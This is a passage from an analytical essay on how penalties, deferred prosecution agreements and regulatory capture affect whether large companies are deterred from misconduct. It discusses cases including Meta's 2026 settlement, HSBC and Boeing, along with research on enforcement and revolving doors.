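- the option of a chronological feed that doesn't use personal data to choose posts
- checks to identify users under 18, and to find and remove those under 13
- an answer within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content
- more tools for parents, and an independent auditor with access to Meta's staff and records.

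The daily limit doesn't cover messages, or videos that last at least 22 minutes, so Meta has an incentive to steer teenagers towards long videos. The time limits last five years, but they become stricter and last ten if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent rules. Meta owes the conditional $5 billion only if all three accept and the most profitable of them must also pay comparable sums. It has nevertheless urged them to join, which is good publicity but also suggests that Meta would rather pay an extra $500 million a year than lose teenagers to apps without limits.

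Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved Meta's $17 billion settlement with the states on 26 August, hours after the parties filed it, according to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*. She questioned the lawyers about the details at a hearing first, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. A judge must decide whether such an agreement is fair, reasonable, equitable and lawful, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026). A judge can approve it without comparing the payment with the defendant's gain. The judgment took effect on 27 August, and the first instalment was due within 30 days. The first product changes are due in late December 2026 and many others in late February 2027, so it is too early to measure their effect on teenagers or on Meta's revenue.

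Investors seemed relieved by the settlement. Meta's shares were up about 1.5% by midday that day (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). They also rose by as much as 7% after the October results, although profit was almost 50% below expectations (The Straits Times, *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race*, 2026). Revenue had beaten forecasts, however, so the second rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the settlement.

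New Mexico then won a larger sum than the other 51 jurisdictions together, in a separate suit over Facebook's sharing of users' data with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. A jury found 43 million violations of state law, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000. *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the judge reduced the resulting $220 billion to $25 billion in October, with interest at 15% a year until Meta pays. The interest would be $3.75 billion a year, about three times the average guaranteed payment under the other settlement.

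A penalty of that size, equal to 12% of Meta's 2025 revenue, would be hard to dismiss as a cost of doing business. But Meta may never pay it in full. Legal experts quoted in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) think the company has a strong basis for getting it reduced on appeal. New Mexico may still recover more than it would have by settling, but the amount is still uncertain eight years after the misconduct became public in 2018.

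Fischer (2026), in *Big Tech's regulatory reckoning crosses the Atlantic*, calculates that European fines on American technology companies totaled well over $15 billion in the previous decade, and writes that the states' settlement exceeds all of them combined. The settlement is that large only if Meta also makes the conditional payments.

### European penalties other than fines

For *Paying the fine is the cheap part* (Schrepel, August 2026), Thibault Schrepel examined 34 EU digital laws and counted 255 provisions that attach a consequence to breaking a rule. Non-monetary penalties are the largest category, at about a third of the total. Schrepel summarizes this finding by calling the loss of the right to operate the most common sanction, ahead of fines.

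But his category includes removing managers and publicly naming offenders, as well as withdrawing a company's authorisation and prohibiting a service, so the total doesn't show how many provisions would let an authority shut a business down. Non-monetary penalties also make up only a third of the provisions, so financial penalties of all kinds may well outnumber them.

Maximum fines vary widely. The Chips Act caps some at €300,000, while the Digital Markets Act allows up to 20% of worldwide turnover for repeat offenders. EU law specifies the consequence of a breach in only 114 of the 255 provisions and leaves it to national governments in the rest, so the same offence can cost a company more in one country than in another.

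A company can set money aside for a capped fine but can't budget for a ban in the same way, so in theory a ban is the stronger deterrent. However, Schrepel counted what the laws permit, not how often authorities use these powers. A regulator can credibly threaten to withdraw a small cryptocurrency firm's authorisation, but a threat to close a platform with hundreds of millions of European users is as hard to believe as a threat to close a country's largest bank.

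## Prosecuting companies thought too big to convict

A criminal conviction can close a large company, because some businesses can't operate with one. American prosecutors have been wary of that power since 2002, when they indicted Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world.

Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as regulators began asking questions, and in March 2002 the Justice Department charged the firm itself with obstructing justice. A jury convicted it in June. The SEC doesn't let convicted firms audit listed companies, so Andersen gave up that work by the end of August, and most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other jobs. By 2005 the firm did little besides handle lawsuits. That year the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction,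 because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, many prosecutors and defence lawyers concluded that indicting a large firm could destroy it and that innocent people would suffer most of the harm. Eric Holder, as deputy attorney general, had already instructed prosecutors in 1999 guidelines to consider the harm to blameless employees and shareholders. When the Justice Department investigated KPMG, another of the big accounting firms, over illegal tax shelters, it settled in 2005 for a deferred prosecution agreement and $456 million. A conviction might have left the world with only three big accounting firms.

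Andersen may be a poor guide to other companies. Clients were already leaving before the indictment, because an auditor depends on its reputation and the Enron scandal had ruined Andersen's. The conviction also did so much damage because, under a rule for auditors, Andersen needed the SEC's permission to keep auditing, while a carmaker doesn't need that permission to make cars.

In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff followed 54 listed companies that US courts had convicted between 2001 and 2010, and found none that failed because of the conviction. Andersen was a partnership, so it wasn't among them. With no failures in 54 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. Prosecutors would also have offered deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) to the companies they most expected to collapse. Markoff's result therefore shows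 that conviction is usually survivable for the kind of company that prosecutors chose to convict, but not that the companies offered DPAs would have survived conviction.

Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014, and Citicorp, JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and the Royal Bank of Scotland did so in 2015 for rigging currency markets. None of these convictions brought down a bank, partly because regulators granted waivers that let the banks keep permissions they would otherwise have lost automatically. A government can therefore convict a global bank without destroying it, but a conviction that takes away no permissions may add little to the deterrent effect of the fine.

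### The decision not to charge HSBC

In December 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted breaking US laws on money laundering and sanctions. Drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through the bank, and it had hidden transactions with countries under sanctions, such as Iran. It paid $1.92 billion, about 9% of that year's pre-tax profit, and signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement (DPA). No HSBC employee faced charges over the violations.

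*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, draws on Treasury records that the committee obtained after about three years of requests and subpoenas. The records indicate that the Justice Department's own money-laundering section recommended prosecuting HSBC. Senior officials, including Holder, by then attorney general, overruled it because they feared serious damage to the financial system.

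The bank also seems to have had some bargaining power. Holder gave HSBC until 14 November to accept a "take-it-or-leave-it" deal, but the staff found that the bank won significant changes in the weeks after the deadline. Meanwhile, federal officials were hurrying to finish before New York's state banking regulator did. The department sent HSBC settlement figures before asking the Treasury's sanctions office whether they covered all the violations.

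The staff worked for Republicans and were investigating a Democratic administration, and the committee never formally adopted their report. The Justice Department also refused to hand over its records, so the evidence comes from Treasury officials who had watched the decision from outside. But Holder had already said something similar in public. In March 2013 he told the Senate that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, and that warnings about how prosecution would affect the national or even the world economy had "an inhibiting impact" (Childress 2013, *Holder*). He was speaking about large banks in general, and he later retreated from the remark. He also defended the department's record, arguing that much of what bankers had done before the financial crisis was wrong but not clearly illegal.

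That defence doesn't explain the HSBC case, because the bank had admitted the offences. The records show officials acting almost exactly like the enforcer in the earlier two-stage example, who declines to punish because of the collateral harm. These records are the best direct evidence that size protected a company from conviction. The officials' fear may not have been justified. Other global banks pleaded guilty within three years without causing a crisis, although by then regulators had had more time to prepare and Europe's banks were in less trouble than in 2012.

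### Who gets an agreement and who gets convicted

Brandon Garrett, a law professor, collected companies' deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements by hand because the government had published no complete list. His book *Too Big to Jail* (2014) covers 255 that federal prosecutors signed between 2001 and 2012. Only about a quarter of them required an independent monitor to check whether the company kept its promises. In the rest, prosecutors relied mainly on what the company told them.

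Public Citizen's *During Biden's Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell* tracks the same change by presidential term. Public Citizen is an advocacy group that wants more prosecutions, but its prosecution figures come from the US Sentencing Commission, a government body. The group calls DPAs and NPAs "leniency agreements".

| Presidential term | Successful prosecutions | DPAs and NPAs | DPAs and NPAs as a share of the total |
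|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, first | 455 | 7 | 2% |
| Clinton, second | 1,001 | 6 | 1% |
| Bush, first | 820 | 14 | 2% |
| Bush, second | 800 | 102 | 11% |
| Obama, first | 673 | 133 | 17% |
| Obama, second | 647 | 182 | 22% |
| Trump, first | 442 | 137 | 24% |
| Biden | 382 | 74 | 16% |

The companies that get agreements tend to be large, while those that get convicted are mostly small. About 70% of the 4,946 companies that the federal government prosecuted between 1992 and 2021 had fewer than 50 employees, and only about 6% had 1,000 or more. Well under 1% of American employers have that many employees, so a company of that size is still more likely than a small one to be convicted. But such companies employ close to half of the private workforce, so they face far fewer convictions per employee than small ones do.

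Lenience may not explain all of the difference. In a firm of ten people, the owner is often the offender, and convicting the firm harms few other people. A large company can also afford to investigate itself and hand over the results, which prosecutors reward. These are reasonable grounds for treating large companies differently, but they still mean a company can reduce its expected penalty by being large.

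### Boeing

Boeing's prosecutors, unlike HSBC's, had to decide whether to carry out the threat in the company's agreement. The case concerned the 737 MAX, an airliner with software that could repeatedly push the nose down if one sensor gave a faulty reading. Boeing deceived the officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) who decided how much training pilots needed, and most pilots didn't know the software existed. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

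In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and, the same day, filed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Boeing admitted the offence, paid a penalty of $243.6 million and promised to improve its compliance programme. It also agreed to pay $500 million to the victims' families and $1.77 billion to airlines. On 5 January 2024, two days before the term ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. In May the department announced that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to build a programme that could prevent and detect fraud.

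Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. According to Fortune (2025), his objections included that diversity policies could make race a factor in choosing Boeing's compliance monitor and that Boeing could veto the government's choice. The Justice Department then signed a *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) with Boeing and asked the judge to dismiss the charge, rather than negotiating a new plea or going to trial.

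| | 2021 DPA | 2024 plea deal (rejected) | 2025 NPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | No | Yes | No |
| New criminal penalty | $243.6 million | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Fund for victims' families | $500 million | Court to decide | $444.5 million |
| Required compliance spending | No fixed sum | $455 million | $455 million |
| Outside oversight | No monitor | Independent monitor | Consultant chosen by Boeing |
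| Length | 3 years | 3 years of probation | 2 years |

Only about a fifth of the roughly $1.1 billion in Boeing's 2025 agreement is a penalty. Boeing must spend another two-fifths on its own compliance, safety and quality programmes, and anything it had already spent on them since July 2024 counts towards that amount. When the Justice Department proposed the same sum in the plea deal, it calculated that this would raise Boeing's yearly compliance spending about 75% above its earlier plans. The new penalty was 0.4% of Boeing's 2024 revenue, close to the average that Lund and Sarin found for repeat offenders.

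The two criminal penalties total $487.2 million, which the department described as the legal maximum. That is twice what the department calculated Boeing saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots. In the economic models, a fine of twice the gain deters only if the chance of punishment is greater than one in two.

The Justice Department gave its reasons for settling with Boeing in its *Government Status Report and Consent Motion to Continue the Motions in Limine* (2025). It argued that a settlement would bring immediate benefits and avoid the risk of losing at trial. It also said that Boeing had improved its compliance programme and that the FAA had put full-time inspectors in each of the company's major factories. Relatives or lawyers of more than 110 victims either supported a settlement or didn't oppose it, and one relative wrote that his grief returned whenever the case came up in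 court. Nearly 100 families opposed the deal, according to *Boeing won't face a criminal conspiracy charge* (Yamat and Stengle, 2025). The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a pro-business legal group, commented that only an outright refusal to prosecute would have been better for a corporate target.

O'Connor granted the dismissal in November 2025 but rejected much of the department's reasoning. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he called the claimed risk of losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime. Juries sometimes acquit despite strong evidence, but prosecutors rarely have better evidence than a signed confession. The department had pointed out that a jury acquitted one of Boeing's technical pilots. O'Connor replied that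 the pilot had claimed to be a scapegoat for the company's culture, which was the department's own case against Boeing.

He was also troubled by the lack of a monitor. A year earlier, prosecutors had insisted that Boeing couldn't repair its culture without one, and now they trusted it to hire its own consultant. He still had to grant the dismissal. Under the precedents that bind him, a judge can refuse a dismissal only if the prosecutor acts in bad faith, for example by taking a bribe, or offers no real reasons. Disagreeing with the prosecutor about the public interest isn't enough.

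The families also lost on appeal. In the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (31 March 2026), three judges held that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, so the families could no longer challenge it. The judges also held that they had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal. The same court had told the families in 2023 that their challenge was premature, and their lawyer complained of a "bait-and-switch" in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). The families asked the full court to rehear the case (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, April 2026), but it had refused by 26 May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

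A deferred prosecution agreement deters further offences only if the company believes that prosecutors will revive the charge. Boeing broke its promises while the charge was still pending and the government held its confession, yet it avoided a conviction. Prosecutors did follow through in 2015, when they revoked a non-prosecution agreement with the Swiss bank UBS, which then had to plead guilty to manipulating interest rates. The Fifth Circuit also confirmed that they can charge Boeing again if it breaches its new agreement. But the Boeing case gives other large companies less reason to fear a conviction if they break such agreements.

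Boeing is weaker evidence than HSBC that importance itself protects a company. It is one of only two large makers of airliners and a major defence contractor, but the department didn't give either fact as a reason for the settlement. The 20-month grounding of the 737 MAX also cost Boeing more than the criminal case did, at around $20 billion. In May 2026 a jury awarded the family of one victim $49.5 million, a fifth of the new criminal penalty.

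### The fall in prosecutions

The Boeing settlement came during a long decline in corporate prosecutions. Federal prosecutors won cases against 304 companies in 2000 and 80 in the 2024 fiscal year, the lowest number in three decades, according to Public Citizen. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the fall because 2000 was an unusually busy year. Measured from the average of 250 a year in Clinton's second term, the fall is about two-thirds.

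Deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements explain only part of the decline in corporate prosecutions. Between Clinton's second term and Obama's second term, prosecutions fell by 354 and agreements rose by 176, so agreements could account for at most half of the drop in prosecutions. Under Biden, prosecutions fell by 265 and agreements by 108 compared with Obama's second term, although Biden's attorney general had promised to be tougher on corporate crime. Prosecutions fell under presidents of both parties, so a single administration's friendliness to business can't explain the decline.

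The retreat from prosecution went further in 2025 and 2026. *The white-collar defence lawyers with nothing to do* (Wiggins and Palma, 2026) reported that 2025 had fewer white-collar prosecutions than any year since at least 1986. The Economist's *There's never been a better time to commit financial fraud* (2026) reported 2,008 cases in the six months to the end of March 2026. At that rate, the annual total would be half what it was 20 years earlier. Both articles used figures that Syracuse University compiles from Justice Department records. Most white-collar defendants are individuals, so the totals are a better measure of the government's general effort against fraud than of its treatment of large companies.

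The SEC brought five actions against listed companies and their subsidiaries between October 2025 and March 2026, the fewest for the first half of its fiscal year in at least 16 years, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC corporate enforcement hits multi-decade low as agency refocuses on fraud* (2026). The SEC usually brings more cases in the second half, and the five were more than the three it brought in the previous six months. But it has dropped three cases against such companies since the change of administration, after dropping none in the previous 16 years.

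Public Citizen's *Trump's Cascade of Canceled Corporate Enforcement Against Over 200 Corporations*, from October 2026, gives the broadest count. An earlier version of the tally included investigations that agencies had paused as well as cases they had dropped, so some companies on such a list could still face enforcement. It also included one company that had already pleaded guilty. In March 2025, Trump pardoned the company that owns the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, apparently the first time a president had pardoned a corporation.

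The Justice Department still prosecutes fraud. In June 2025 it announced charges against 324 people in a health-care fraud operation led by its Fraud Section, over schemes that it valued at more than $14.6 billion. It called the operation the largest of its kind. But the defendants were mostly doctors, pharmacists and owners of small businesses, so the operation is weak evidence of whether a company like Boeing has reason to fear prosecution.

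### The pause in foreign-bribery cases

The clearest change in policy concerned the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans companies from bribing foreign officials. In February 2025 Trump ordered a 180-day pause in new cases, arguing that the law put American companies at a disadvantage. The Justice Department resumed enforcement in June under new guidelines, which gave priority to bribery that involves drug cartels, threatens national security or takes business from American companies. In the meantime it had closed several investigations, and the oil company PetroNor told investors that an executive order was a factor in its case.

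The threat of enforcement was already weak. In *Foreign Bribery: Incentives and Enforcement* (2017), Karpoff, Lee and Martin estimated that a company paying bribes had only about a 6% chance of facing an enforcement action. Penalties would have to be about nine times as large for a company to expect bribery to be unprofitable.

Yet even this enforcement seems to have changed how large companies behave. *Reversing the Resource Curse* (2024), by Hans Christensen, Mark Maffett and Thomas Rauter, uses satellite images of night-time lights to measure economic activity around mines and oil fields in Africa. After the United States began enforcing the law much more vigorously in the mid-2000s, activity grew more around sites whose owners were subject to it than around other sites, which is consistent with less of the money going to corrupt officials. The owners weren't randomly assigned, and lights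 are an indirect measure of bribery. But the study covers multinationals, and prosecutors settled most of the bribery cases of those years through DPAs, NPAs and fines. The results suggest that prosecutors can deter large companies without convicting many of them, provided they bring cases regularly.

It is too early to measure the effects of the pause. Bribery cases often take years to surface, and the usual time limit for charges is five years, so a later administration could still prosecute a bribe from the spring of 2025, and a cautious company would take that into account. If bribery increases, it will probably show up first in measures like the African study's rather than in case counts, because fewer investigations will produce fewer recorded cases whatever companies are doing.

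A prosecution file exists because somebody committed an offence, so it records a case in which the threat of prosecution failed. HSBC's file doesn't show how many other banks hired more compliance staff in response to its $1.92 billion settlement. A fall from 304 convictions to 80 could in principle mean that companies had become more honest. That explanation is unlikely for 2025 and 2026, because the recent fall followed announced changes in policy, but the earlier decline is harder to interpret.

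### Whether agreements prevent repeat offending

Prosecutors defend deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) as a way to reform a company without the collateral harm of a conviction. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2009 that the Justice Department had no measures for judging whether the agreements reduced corporate crime. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that between 10% and 20% of major corporate settlements involved companies that had settled before. Public Citizen calculates that 15% of DPAs and non-prosecution agreements (NPAs) with large companies involve repeat offenders.

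These percentages can't settle the question. Very large companies would appear repeatedly even if the agreements worked well, for the reasons that complicate Lund and Sarin's data. The order of the agreements can also mislead. After its 2012 agreement, HSBC signed two more DPAs, in 2018 for misusing clients' information in currency trades and in 2019 for helping Americans evade tax, but both covered misconduct from before 2012. The currency trades took place in 2010 and 2011, and the tax offences ended in 2010.

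A fair test would compare companies that signed agreements with similar companies that courts convicted, and count only offences committed afterwards. But prosecutors choose which companies get which treatment, so the groups would differ from the start. A company with a cooperative board, for instance, is more likely both to get a DPA and to behave well later. The evidence therefore doesn't show that DPAs lead to more repeat offending than convictions do, or that they reform companies. Boeing's case shows that a company can spend three years under an agreement without building the programme it had promised. It also shows that prosecutors without a monitor may not find out until after an accident, in this case part of an aeroplane falling off.

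### Prosecuting managers

Charging the people responsible threatens them with prison and avoids most of the collateral harm, since a bank can survive losing a vice-president. Garrett found in *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015) that prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of cases where the company had signed a deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreement. Few of those individuals were senior executives.

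Prosecutors who did charge individuals have a mixed record. Banks paid billions of dollars to settle claims that their traders had manipulated Libor, a benchmark interest rate, but American appeal courts threw out the convictions of several traders. In 2025 Britain's Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Tom Hayes, the best-known Libor trader, who had spent more than five years in prison. The British supermarket chain Tesco signed a deferred prosecution agreement in 2017 and paid £129 million over false accounts. The following year a judge stopped the trial of two of its former executives because the evidence against them was too weak.

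Failed prosecutions of individuals, like those in the Tesco case, have two possible explanations. Guilt may be so widely spread in a large company that no jury can assign it to one person. Or the company may have admitted something prosecutors couldn't have proved, because settling was cheaper than fighting. If the second explanation is right, deferred prosecution agreements are sometimes too harsh, and critics are wrong to treat every one as an escape from conviction. Boeing's case fits the first explanation better. The government charged the company on the basis that two employees had misled the FAA, but the only one it put on trial persuaded a jury that the fault lay higher up.

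Senior executives do occasionally go to prison. Don Blankenship ran Massey Energy, a coal company, when an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 workers in 2010. A jury convicted him of conspiring to break safety rules but acquitted him of the more serious charges, and he served a year. He had supervised the mine unusually closely and recorded many of his own conversations, which gave prosecutors evidence they rarely have.

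Evidence that such cases deter other managers is thin. The best evidence comes from price-fixing, for which American officials send managers to prison, and they believe that convicted companies have stopped reoffending. Price-fixing requires someone to talk to a competitor, so there is an identifiable offender and usually a witness. Imprisoning managers is harder when the offence consists of many people each neglecting something.

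### Sparing companies that confess

The Justice Department has responded by offering companies better terms if they report themselves and their employees. Since May 2025 its Criminal Division has promised not to prosecute a company that reports its own offence, cooperates fully and corrects the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company must give up its profits from the offence. A company that reports itself but narrowly misses the conditions can usually expect a non-prosecution agreement, no monitor and 75% off its fine. In 2026 the department extended a similar policy to almost all of its corporate criminal cases.

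Administrations of both parties have expanded the policy. Public Citizen reports that Monaco excluded companies whose offences were especially serious or profitable or involved senior managers, but that her colleagues later made even those companies eligible. After the 2024 election, one of those colleagues removed large profits from the list of aggravating circumstances. In 2024, for example, the Boston Consulting Group escaped prosecution for bribes paid through its Portuguese office by giving up about $14 million, which the department considered its gain from the bribery.

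Making a company return its gain does not by itself deter the offence. Models of self-reporting discounts suggest that the policy makes more sense for offences that would otherwise stay hidden. If the chance of discovering a bribe is about 6%, prosecutors give up little by waiving a fine they would rarely have collected. A company also can't safely wait until investigators are close, because the promise covers only those that report before discovery is imminent.

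The bargain still depends on what happens to the managers. Cognizant, an American technology company, reported that its employees had arranged a bribe in India, and in 2019 the department declined to prosecute it. Prosecutors charged two of its former executives instead, but the department dropped the case in April 2025, shortly before trial. Outsiders can't tell how often such bargains end this way, because the department doesn't publish every decision not to prosecute a company. Some defence lawyers advertise unpublished ones they have won for clients.

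## Evidence on whether regulators serve the firms they regulate

Officials spared HSBC a conviction because they feared that convicting it would harm others. A regulator may also go easy on a company because the industry has captured the regulator. The expected penalty is then low, even if the law allows large fines. If strong industries capture their regulators more easily than weak ones, penalties deter companies less as their political power grows.

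### Stigler's argument

George Stigler argued in his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though scholars now associate the article with it.

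Stigler argued that a government can help an industry by paying a subsidy, keeping out new competitors, holding back rival products or enforcing a minimum price. He expected established firms to prefer barriers to entry over cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it. His main example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Oil companies would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash.

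A policy that costs the losers twice what the winners gain can survive in a democracy if the losses are spread over many people and the gains go to a few. The oil quotas cost $5 billion, or about $25 for each of roughly 200 million Americans. If a hundred refiners had shared the benefit equally, each would have gained $25 million. A refiner with that much at stake will pay for lobbyists and campaign contributions, and will work to unseat a legislator who refuses to help. A voter has little reason to study oil quotas over $25, and she can't vote on them separately, because an election settles hundreds of issues at once. A small group is also easier to organise, since each member of a large one is tempted to let the others do the work.

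Stigler's own evidence was mixed. His data on truck weight limits fit his theory. In the early 1930s, American states set stricter limits where the railways' average haul was short, because trucks threatened railways most there, and looser limits where farmers owned many trucks. His evidence on which occupations won licensing laws was much weaker, and he conceded that over half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant. The oil quotas also complicate the idea that the biggest companies gain most from politics, since the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest.

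### What would count as proof

Stigler recommended inferring a regulation's purpose from who gains and who loses by it. Almost any regulation benefits somebody, so researchers who use this method will nearly always find a winner. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that this habit has made capture far too easy to diagnose. Their example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission, predicting that it would come to share the railways' point of view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

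Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to show that

- the public interest required a particular policy, on a definition that critics could prove wrong
- policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- the industry intended this, and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move.

In an essay for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Carpenter suggests using the statutes Congress has passed as one measure of the public interest. This makes it easier to meet the first requirement, which is to define that interest. The third requirement, showing that companies influenced officials, is the hardest because companies seldom leave a record of how they did it. Carpenter and Moss think the American case that comes closest to meeting the test is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled who could fly which routes, but they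 consider the proof incomplete even there. They accept that their test will miss some real cases.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. In what they call weak capture, an industry makes a regulator less useful, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Stigler worried mainly about rules that keep competitors out, but the greater danger to deterrence is what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to weaken the rules or stop enforcing them.

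### Two supervisors for the same bank

Strict and lenient regulators are usually difficult to compare because companies can often choose between them. Smaller American banks with state charters are an exception. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining most of these banks every 12 or 18 months, and the banks have no say in whose turn it is. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

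*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades, and 69% of those that left a bank with a rating of 3 or worse. State supervisors upgraded banks more often, which reversed some of these downgrades. Under federal supervision, banks held more capital and admitted to more bad loans, and their lending did not grow more slowly. States with a wider gap between federal and state ratings had more bank failures, though this is only a correlation.

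The rules were identical, so the gap shows that enforcement depends heavily on the enforcer, but it doesn't show that banks had captured the state supervisors. The most lenient states were those where few examiners later got jobs in finance, the opposite of what we would expect if supervisors were soft because they hoped for such jobs. Corruption convictions among a state's officials didn't predict leniency. State supervisors were softer where they had less training and experience, and above all where the local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in unemployment widened the gap by about half.

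A supervisor who fears for local jobs behaves like the enforcer in the two-stage example, who declines to punish a region's main employer. The bank escapes as it would if it had captured the supervisor, though it may have done nothing to cause this. State supervisors were also about 30% more lenient, relative to federal ones, towards banks one standard deviation larger. Larger banks pay higher fees to the state, employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily switch to another supervisor. Agarwal and colleagues can't tell which of these mattered. Most of the banks were small, with average assets of $160 million or less in 1996, and even the larger ones were far smaller than HSBC.

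The cause of the gap is less certain than its existence. The 2012 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators*, by Agarwal and colleagues, listed capture by the industry among the reasons some states were more lenient than others, but the version published in 2014 found no support for supervisors' self-interest as a cause.

### Officials who later join the industry

Many officials leave an agency to work for the firms it regulates or for the lawyers who defend them. Critics of this revolving door fear that officials will do favours for a future employer, and some do. Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force official, discussed a job at Boeing while negotiating with the company to lease refuelling aircraft. ProMarket's *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (2025) cites her guilty plea as an example of the corrupt version of the revolving door. It is harder to tell how officials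 behave on average.

SEC lawyers who left for private practice had generally been tougher. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% later joined private law firms. Those who went to firms that often defend clients against the SEC had won harsher results. An increase in the firm's specialisation in this work from the middle of the scale to the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages, and with slightly more criminal proceedings and charges against chief executives. Defence firms presumably want to hire lawyers who can win such cases, which gives ambitious SEC lawyers a reason to win them.

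However, enforcement was weaker on some measures when these lawyers worked in Washington or joined firms that already employed many former SEC staff. The study also covers only what happened after the SEC filed a case. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could do so more discreetly by not bringing a case at all, and the SEC doesn't release data on companies it investigated but never charged.

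Evidence from US patent examiners supports the concern that regulators favour firms that might hire them. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the law firms that filed them. Examiners who later left for private practice granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that hired them. They also granted more patents to other firms in the same postcode area, where they might have hoped to work, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Later patents cited the favoured ones 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker applications. The patent office assigns applications almost at random within each technical field, so the examiners can't simply have picked the easy ones.

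Examiners and SEC lawyers who hope to join a law firm have different incentives. An examiner can please a firm by granting its client's application, and a busy supervisor will probably approve the decision without much scrutiny. An SEC lawyer usually can't demonstrate skill to a defence firm by losing cases to it. Whether the revolving door weakens enforcement may therefore depend on the job. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), based on the careers of 6,430 directors and executives of the largest US listed companies, likewise concludes that the effect varies with the agency people come from.

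Some federal employees face restrictions on later jobs once their salary passes a threshold, and ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) reports that regulators' salaries bunch just below that threshold. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and bunching appeared there only from 2014. This is good evidence that regulators will give up pay to keep their later job options open, but it doesn't show that they also treat firms leniently.

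People who move from industry to government may bring loyalties with them. deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and other SEC lawyers, though they had data on only 195 pairings of lawyers and cases. Kubic, Silva and Toynbee (2026) studied SEC staff who review filings from companies to which they have indirect ties. Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes old professional loyalties that weaken only after several years in government. Rules that keep new officials away from former employers typically last one or two years and cover mainly direct ties.

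### Political connections

A company can also influence a regulator through the politicians who control its budget and appointments. *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found that companies with long-term political connections, built through campaign contributions and lobbying, were less likely to face SEC enforcement and paid lower penalties when they did. The sample included more than 7,300 corrections of company accounts between 1996 and 2006, according to the International Business Times. The link was stronger for contributions to politicians who could put pressure on the SEC and for payments to lobbyists who had worked there.

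Companies that support politicians may differ from others in ways that also affect enforcement, such as having better lawyers. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* addresses this by studying close elections, where luck largely decides which companies backed the winner. The connected companies polluted as much as the unconnected ones, and the Environmental Protection Agency investigated them as often, but they faced less enforcement and lower penalties under the Clean Air Act. The effect was stronger where the politician had influence over regulators.

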